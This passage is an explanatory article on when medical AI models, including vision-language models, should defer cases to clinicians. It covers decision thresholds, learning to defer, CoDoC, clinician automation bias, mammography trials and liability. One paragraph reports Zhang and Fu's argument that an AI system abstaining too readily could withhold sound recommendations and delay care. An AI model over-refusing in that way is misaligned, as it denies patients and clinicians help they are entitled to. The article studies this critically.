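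The example suggests that the study's falling AUROC doesn't establish that patients with rare conditions were worse off than they would have been with no deferral. An AUROC that covers only accepted patients leaves out the benefit to the 32 affected patients in the example whom the gate sent to a clinician. The other 18 are in danger because the model cleared them with 98% confidence and nobody would look again.

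The researchers also tried giving rare conditions more weight in training. With MedFuse, this raised the average AUROC after rejection from 0.705 to 0.764, but overall ECE worsened from 2 to 5 points. They report that the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant, so extra weight is worth trying but unreliable.

For each important condition, a hospital can count how many affected patients the system identified, deferred and wrongly cleared. In the example those counts are 0, 32 and 18, a problem hidden by the selective error of 2%. The hospital could also break the counts down by age, sex and ethnicity to check for harm to particular groups, which a breakdown by condition can't detect. Any one hospital will have few cases of a rare condition, so some counts will be too small to support a conclusion, and it may be safest to send every suspected case of a rare condition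 to a clinician.

### Repeating the tests on a newer model

The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's latest, and both studies that included it used only text. The brain MRI study used open models, and the masked-lesion test used MedGemma-4B, a small model. These models' failure rates may not carry over to a large commercial model reading the same images. GPT-5.5's results on MetaMedQA are a reason to expect improvement, but they don't show how such a model behaves when the uncertainty comes from the image.

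A hospital can run several of these tests itself at little cost. To test whether the system defers when visual evidence is missing, the hospital could cover the relevant region in films from different patients and record how often the system still gives a diagnosis. If the system defers on all of 59 such films, the hospital can be 95% confident, by the exact binomial test, that it would diagnose fewer than 5% of similar ones. To test whether the system defers when written information is missing, the hospital could delete the deciding fact from real requests and have a clinician confirm that the remaining text is insufficient.

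A system that defers every case would pass all of these tests. The hospital should therefore test each altered case alongside its intact original, to check whether the system defers the altered version and still answers the original correctly. For the chest film, that means one copy with the edge of the lung visible and one with it covered.

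## Handing the case to a clinician

A system that follows Chow's rule for deferring cases may still do little good, because the rule assumes that the clinician is always right. The benefit of deferring a case depends on whether the clinician does better than the model on it, and on how clinicians behave after the model defers to them.

### Adding the clinician's errors to the rule

Let e be the chance that the clinician gets the case wrong. As before, p is the chance that the model's answer is right, E is the cost of an error and R is the cost of a review. Deferring now has an expected loss of R + e × E instead of R, so the condition for answering becomes:

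p ≥ 1 − R/E − e

If an error counts as much as 50 reviews and the clinician is wrong 4% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.94. A model with a 95% chance of being right about the pneumothorax should answer, because the expected loss is 2.5 reviews for answering and 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 for deferring.

The value of e should come from similar cases. A radiologist who is wrong about 4% of all chest films might be wrong about 15% of those with a blurred line near the lung. For these films the threshold would be 0.83, so a model with p = 0.90 should answer. But if the radiologist can also order a CT scan, and the scan and review together add a loss equal to three ordinary reviews and cut e to 1%, the total loss is 3.5 reviews for deferring and 5 for answering, so the model should defer. R and e therefore have to cover everything that happens after the handover.

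A hospital can't estimate e from labels its own radiologists supplied, because the radiologists would then be right by definition. It needs a stronger reference, such as a biopsy, a later CT scan or a panel of experts.

Results from a medical VLM show how much the clinician's error rate matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a version of LLaVA-Med fine-tuned to classify brain tumours. The model was wrong on 34 of 1,000 test images. A gate withheld 18 of its answers, 12 of which were wrong. The table gives the total loss in reviews, counting each error as 50 reviews. The 4% clinician error rate is invented.

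| Policy | Clinician never wrong | Clinician wrong on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers every case | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Gate defers 18 cases | 1,118 | 1,154 |
| Clinician reads every case | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Deferring every case is the best policy if the clinician is never wrong, but the gate is best by a wide margin if the clinician is wrong on 4% of cases. The 18 deferred images are probably harder than average, but even if the clinician got half of them wrong, the gate's total loss would be 1,568 reviews, still less than the loss from letting the model answer every case. These results depend on the model's 96.6% accuracy, which is far above the accuracy Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found for general-purpose models on brain MRI.

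### Learning which cases to hand over

A system can learn from past cases whether the model or the clinician tends to do better, instead of estimating p and e separately. Researchers call this learning to defer. This method trains a rejector, which accepts or defers each answer, to minimise the total penalty for errors and reviews. The rejector needs a record of the clinicians' mistakes as well as the model's, whereas an ordinary confidence gate needs only the model's. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues framed deferral in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models, and later work examined how to train such systems with fewer examples and how to estimate the expert's chance of being right.

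Learning to defer can still leave clinicians with a lot of work. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* tested the approach on detecting patients' other illnesses from health records. A network that handled every patient had an F1 score of 0.70. To reach 0.82 on the patients it kept, a standard learning-to-defer algorithm passed 54% of patients to human experts, while a version that also used the network's uncertainty passed 49%.

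Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described CoDoC, an early system of this kind for clinical imaging, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC uses only the score from an existing image classifier, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it isn't allowed to modify. A higher score means disease is more likely, and the classifier calls a case positive when the score passes a set threshold.

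CoDoC learns from a tuning set that records, for each case, the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. It estimates how often the classifier and the clinician are right at each score, and the hospital chooses how much weight to give sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). It then defers to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician does better.

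In an invented example, the classifier gives 100 chest films scores near 0.5. It is correct on 70 of them and the radiologist on 85, so CoDoC would defer new films with similar scores to the radiologist. On another 100 films with scores near 0.02, the classifier is correct on 99 and the radiologist on 97, so CoDoC would use the classifier's answer for films like these. The example leaves out how CoDoC weights sensitivity and specificity.

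With few tuning cases, many deferral ranges can fit the data equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which picks out one range. Smoothing made almost no difference with large tuning sets, but it did better than a direct search for thresholds on a US tuning set with only 26 cancers.

### Where CoDoC helped and where it could not

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from the UK and the US and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity. Where the researchers reported two settings of CoDoC, the table shows the one chosen to improve specificity.

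| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, a population new to the AI | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| US mammograms, a different AI | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
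| Tuberculosis, system 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, system 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each UK mammogram, and a third sometimes settles disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process, it detected cancers at the same rate as double reading alone, with fewer false positives, and the average number of readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The figures in the fourth row are fairly uncertain because that test set had only about 30 cancers.

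In the tuberculosis study, five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists read the same X-rays, and a laboratory test on sputum established who had the disease. All five systems did better than the radiologists overall, but the radiologists were still better on X-rays that the systems scored in certain ranges. By deferring to the radiologists in those cases, CoDoC improved the specificity of only three of the five systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. A radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four patients.

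For the two strongest systems, deferral did not help. System 5's specificity rose, but its sensitivity fell, and the AI could have made much the same trade by raising its own threshold. To test whether a better deferral rule would have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it directly on the test cases. It still barely improved on the AI alone, so no rule that used only the confidence score could have done much better on those patients. A hospital can run the same check on its own data before paying for radiologists to read deferred films.

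*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that stages liver scarring from CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Choosing between them case by case left radiologists with 74% to 92% fewer scans to assess.

The evidence for CoDoC comes from replaying old cases, in which clinicians had read the images in their normal work without knowing that an AI would defer any of them. It therefore doesn't show whether clinicians read an image the same way when they know the system has deferred it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds that studies of learning to defer usually simulate the human readings.

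### What clinicians do when the model abstains

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how clinicians respond when a model abstains. The participants were 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe form of breathing difficulty. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause it, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients, including a chest X-ray, and decided which treatments to give.

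Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI model's predictions and 134 to see predictions from a model that sometimes abstained. When it abstained on one of the three conditions, the screen displayed "the model defers to you", while the predictions for the other conditions usually stayed visible. Before starting, clinicians in this second group had to confirm that they understood an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

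The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. The table compares treatment decisions for the conditions on which the model would abstain.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown, mostly wrong | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
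| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining removed the increase in unneeded treatment that the wrong predictions caused. It did not reduce missed treatment, which was as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and 11 percentage points more common than with no AI. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment was statistically significant.

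Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions, or they may have given more weight to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. The rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher under abstention among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and 13 points higher among those who had not. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians.

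In the study's main comparison, clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or simply having an AI in the task could explain some of the missed treatments. The random assignment supports only the comparison between the two AI groups, where clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments with abstention but did not miss fewer needed ones. Clinicians may also behave differently with real patients than in an online survey. The study's gate used the right diagnoses to choose what to withhold, and a real gate would do worse without them.

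The result matters most for a model that answers several questions about one image. Suppose a medical VLM reports a normal heart size and no fluid around the lungs, but abstains on pneumothorax. A busy doctor could read the missing answer as a negative finding. It may be safer to mark pneumothorax as "not assessed" and send the whole image to a radiologist, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this design.

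The study also affects the threshold, because the clinicians were wrong in 38% of these decisions without AI and 45% when the model abstained. If one error counts as much as 50 reviews, using the first figure for e gives a threshold of 0.60 and using the second gives 0.53. A hospital should therefore measure e on cases that its system has deferred, with the same message on the screen. Frequent abstention might also change how clinicians treat the answers they receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that better advice helps only if people remain willing to accept it, and that few studies have looked at how people respond to abstention.

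### What to show alongside the case

A system can pass the film to the radiologist without comment, or it can add its answer, its confidence or its reasons. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing an AI's reliability, although the task was not medical. The 272 online volunteers judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

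| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI answer only | 79.0% |
| AI answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, by one or two correct answers out of 40. Knowing that the AI was right 80% of the time gave participants no way to tell which answers to doubt.

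Members of the same team later presented these results as lessons for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). The abstract recommends showing how well a system performed on similar past cases, and describes this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support this as strongly, because confidence scores helped at least as much as accuracy on similar cases. When the AI was wrong but the displayed figure was high, participants in both groups became more likely to follow the AI, with no significant difference between the groups. Accuracy on similar cases is still attractive for a medical VLM, since a hospital can calculate it from its own records even when the model's stated confidence is useless. For example, a radiologist might see that the model was right about 71% of earlier portable films taken with the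 patient lying down.

The system could also give the clinician its reasoning. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a "guided deferral" system in which a language model passes on an uncertain case with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. This summary could save time, but it could lead the clinician to repeat the model's mistake. On the chest film, a note about "a visible pleural line" would steer the radiologist towards diagnosing a pneumothorax before they had looked for a skin fold.

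*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* proposes letting the rejector use the model's answer, defer to a clinician who sees the model's advice, or defer to one who doesn't. Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of 0.80 of being correct, an error has a loss of 50, and a clinician's review has a loss of 1. Using the model's answer then has an expected loss of 10. If a clinician is wrong 12% of the time without the advice and 8% of the time with it, deferring has an expected loss of 7 without the advice and 5 with it, so the system should defer and show the advice. If the advice is misleading and would raise the clinician's error rate to 20%, showing it would raise the expected loss to 11, so the system should defer without showing it. Learning these error rates requires clinicians to read many cases both with and without advice.

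### Choosing cases when review time is short

A hospital may not have enough radiologists to read every case below the threshold. It should then choose the cases where review prevents the most harm:

benefit of review = (1 − p − e) × E − R

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two films. If the radiologist is wrong 5% of the time on films like the first and 25% on films like the second, the benefit of handing over the case is 11.5 reviews for the first film and 1.5 for the second. The model's confidence alone would rank the films equally. The radiologist should read the first film, and the second may need a different test.

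The value of E can also vary between patients. *CRS-Triage* (2026) compared ways of choosing which emergency patients a model should triage itself. One method chose the patients with the lowest expected penalty, counting undertreatment as worse than overtreatment. Another used a confidence score that also reflected how reliable and consistent each source of data was. When the model triaged 80% of the patients in one large dataset, it underestimated the urgency of 4.7% of them using the confidence score and 5.1% using the expected penalty. The difference is small, but it suggests that a rule based on expected penalties is limited by the accuracy of the probabilities it uses.

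Deferred cases also tend to take more work than average. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a gate on images from inside the digestive tract. The model kept the 25% of cases where it was most certain, and its accuracy on them was 85%, compared with 68% on all cases. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, with specificity reaching 98.5%. Clinicians received the other 75%, which contained most of the remaining abnormalities. The model detected only 61% of the abnormal cases it kept, so letting it clear cases alone would be unsafe.

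*SCOUT* (2026) shows how quickly review work can grow as the error limit tightens. SCOUT finds the tissue on digital pathology slides and flags slides where it may have failed. With a limit of 10%, it flagged 31.4% of the slides, and undetected failures remained in 11 of 113 groups of slides. Flagging the same share at random would have left an average of 16. With a limit of 5%, only three failures went undetected, but people had to review 69% of the groups. Those three failures are about 9% of the roughly 35 groups that nobody reviewed. This is above 5% because the limit also counts the reviewed groups.

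Deferring too often is also a problem. In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) argue that an AI system drafting treatment guidelines could withhold sound recommendations and delay care if it abstains too readily. They propose tracking both kinds of error. For a medical VLM, that means counting the deferred cases the model got right as well as the accepted cases it got wrong.

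### Reviewing the evidence before the diagnosis

A check that uses few resources can sometimes show whether a more demanding one is necessary. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this approach with Qwen3.5-4B, a small text model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The model asks about symptoms, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The system then hides the diagnosis and the reasoning and asks the same model whether the evidence collected is enough to support a diagnosis.

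The model chooses among five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The system reads the probability of each level, corrects for the model's tendency to favour some levels even when it has no evidence, and takes the average:

sufficiency = Σ value of level × corrected probability

If the corrected probabilities from lowest to highest are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, the score is 0.85. Hiding the reasoning should avoid the problem Welch and colleagues found, that stating a conclusion makes the model more confident in it. The score also spreads cases out better than stated confidence did. When the researchers asked the model to state a probability, it gave either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so no threshold could separate the most certain half.

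Before using the system, a hospital tests it on local cases and picks one of three procedures:

1. Run the model once and accept the half of cases with the highest sufficiency scores.
2. If that fails the test, run the model five times and accept the cases where the runs agree most.
3. If that also fails, defer every case.

A procedure passes if the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right.

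The model was right for 84% of 551 patients with common acute conditions. Among the half with the highest sufficiency scores, it was right 98.9% of the time, with three errors. Selecting patients by agreement among five runs worked equally well but needed about five times as much computing, and selecting them by token probability gave only 89.8% accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy with the sufficiency score extends down to 96.9%, so the result does not establish an error rate below 2%.

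The single run was less reliable for abdominal pain, where several diseases look alike. Accuracy among accepted cases was 96.7% with one run and 99.0% with five, so these patients needed the second procedure. The system deferred every patient in a mixture of specialties, where the model was right only 48% of the time. It also deferred all liver cancer patients when their imaging results were missing, and extra runs couldn't help these patients because they repeated the same wrong diagnosis. The model worked from text, including written imaging findings, so the method still needs to be tested on images. A VLM would have to judge whether the film is clear enough, which masked-lesion tests suggest small models do poorly.

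Clinicians can also correct the model instead of taking over the case. In *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025), Liang, Wang and colleagues did this for medical VLMs with 4.2 billion parameters. Their system measures the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and sends the most uncertain 5% of answers to an expert. The expert highlights or edits key words in reference text that the system has found, and the model answers again with more weight on those words:

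adjusted score = 1.5 × ln p(with highlights) − 0.5 × ln p(highlights suppressed)

Suppose that adding the highlighted text to the prompt raises the probability of "skin fold" from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers that of "collapsed lung" from 0.90 to 0.70. The adjustment and rescaling then raise "skin fold" further, to 0.46, but "collapsed lung" is still more likely, at 0.54.

With the newer of two models, expert input on 5% of answers raised the overall score on two radiology datasets, from 82.0% to 84.7% on VQA-RAD and from 85.2% to 87.8% on SLAKE. On PathVQA, the score rose from 65.2% to 69.6%. The uncertainty score had an AUROC above 0.8 on all three datasets, so it was a reasonable guide to which answers needed expert input.

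No clinician took part in most of this test. For open-ended questions, Liang and colleagues used the correct answer as the expert's input, and for yes-or-no questions they mostly generated the highlights automatically. The gains were therefore measured as if the expert were always right. Replacing the flagged answers with that expert's answers would have scored at least as well, so the experiment does not show that returning the case to the model helps. It could help if a radiologist can highlight a few words faster than they can answer the question, but the study did not measure this.

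### Evidence from breast screening

The strongest evidence from real care comes from a Swedish trial of AI in mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and also helped them detect cancers.

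| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers appear between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because they include cancers that the screening missed. With AI-supported screening, their rate was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the radiologists had fewer scans to read.

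The trial tested a specialised mammography system, not a vision-language model that reasons in steps, and at least one radiologist read every scan. It therefore supports using AI to allocate radiologists' attention, but it doesn't show that a system could safely clear normal chest X-rays alone and refer only the rest. The extra cancers may have been found through better sorting, help with detection or both, because the trial didn't test the two uses separately.

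A hospital could introduce a medical VLM in a similar way. It would use the model's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a film, and nobody would rely on the model alone. This would produce the records of model and clinician errors needed to estimate p and e, although the hospital would also have to send a random sample of the cases where the model was confident for double reading. Without that sample, it would learn least about the cases where the model was confident but wrong.

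### Who remains responsible

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override their output. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it doesn't cover a medical VLM that reads X-rays for diagnosis. Neither law sets a maximum selective error or calibration error, which leaves makers to propose a limit and provide evidence for it.

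An override button is weak protection if clinicians have no time to use it or no reliable sign of when they should. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could always overrule the AI, but they still made more mistakes when its predictions were wrong. These results suggest that oversight also needs testing with the people who will do it.

Clinicians may also worry about liability when they disagree with a model that is more accurate on average. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that higher average accuracy alone does not create a legal duty to follow the AI. Such a duty would also depend on lawful approval, the hospital's endorsement, whether the tool suits the patient and whether the clinician can interpret its output. If these conditions are not met, a clinician who departs from the advice reasonably and openly should not be liable. It also argues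 that a tool that only sorts the radiology queue does not relieve the clinician of responsibility for missed findings. A hospital using a deferral system should record what the model reported, what it withheld and what the clinician saw, so that a later review can establish where a mistake arose.
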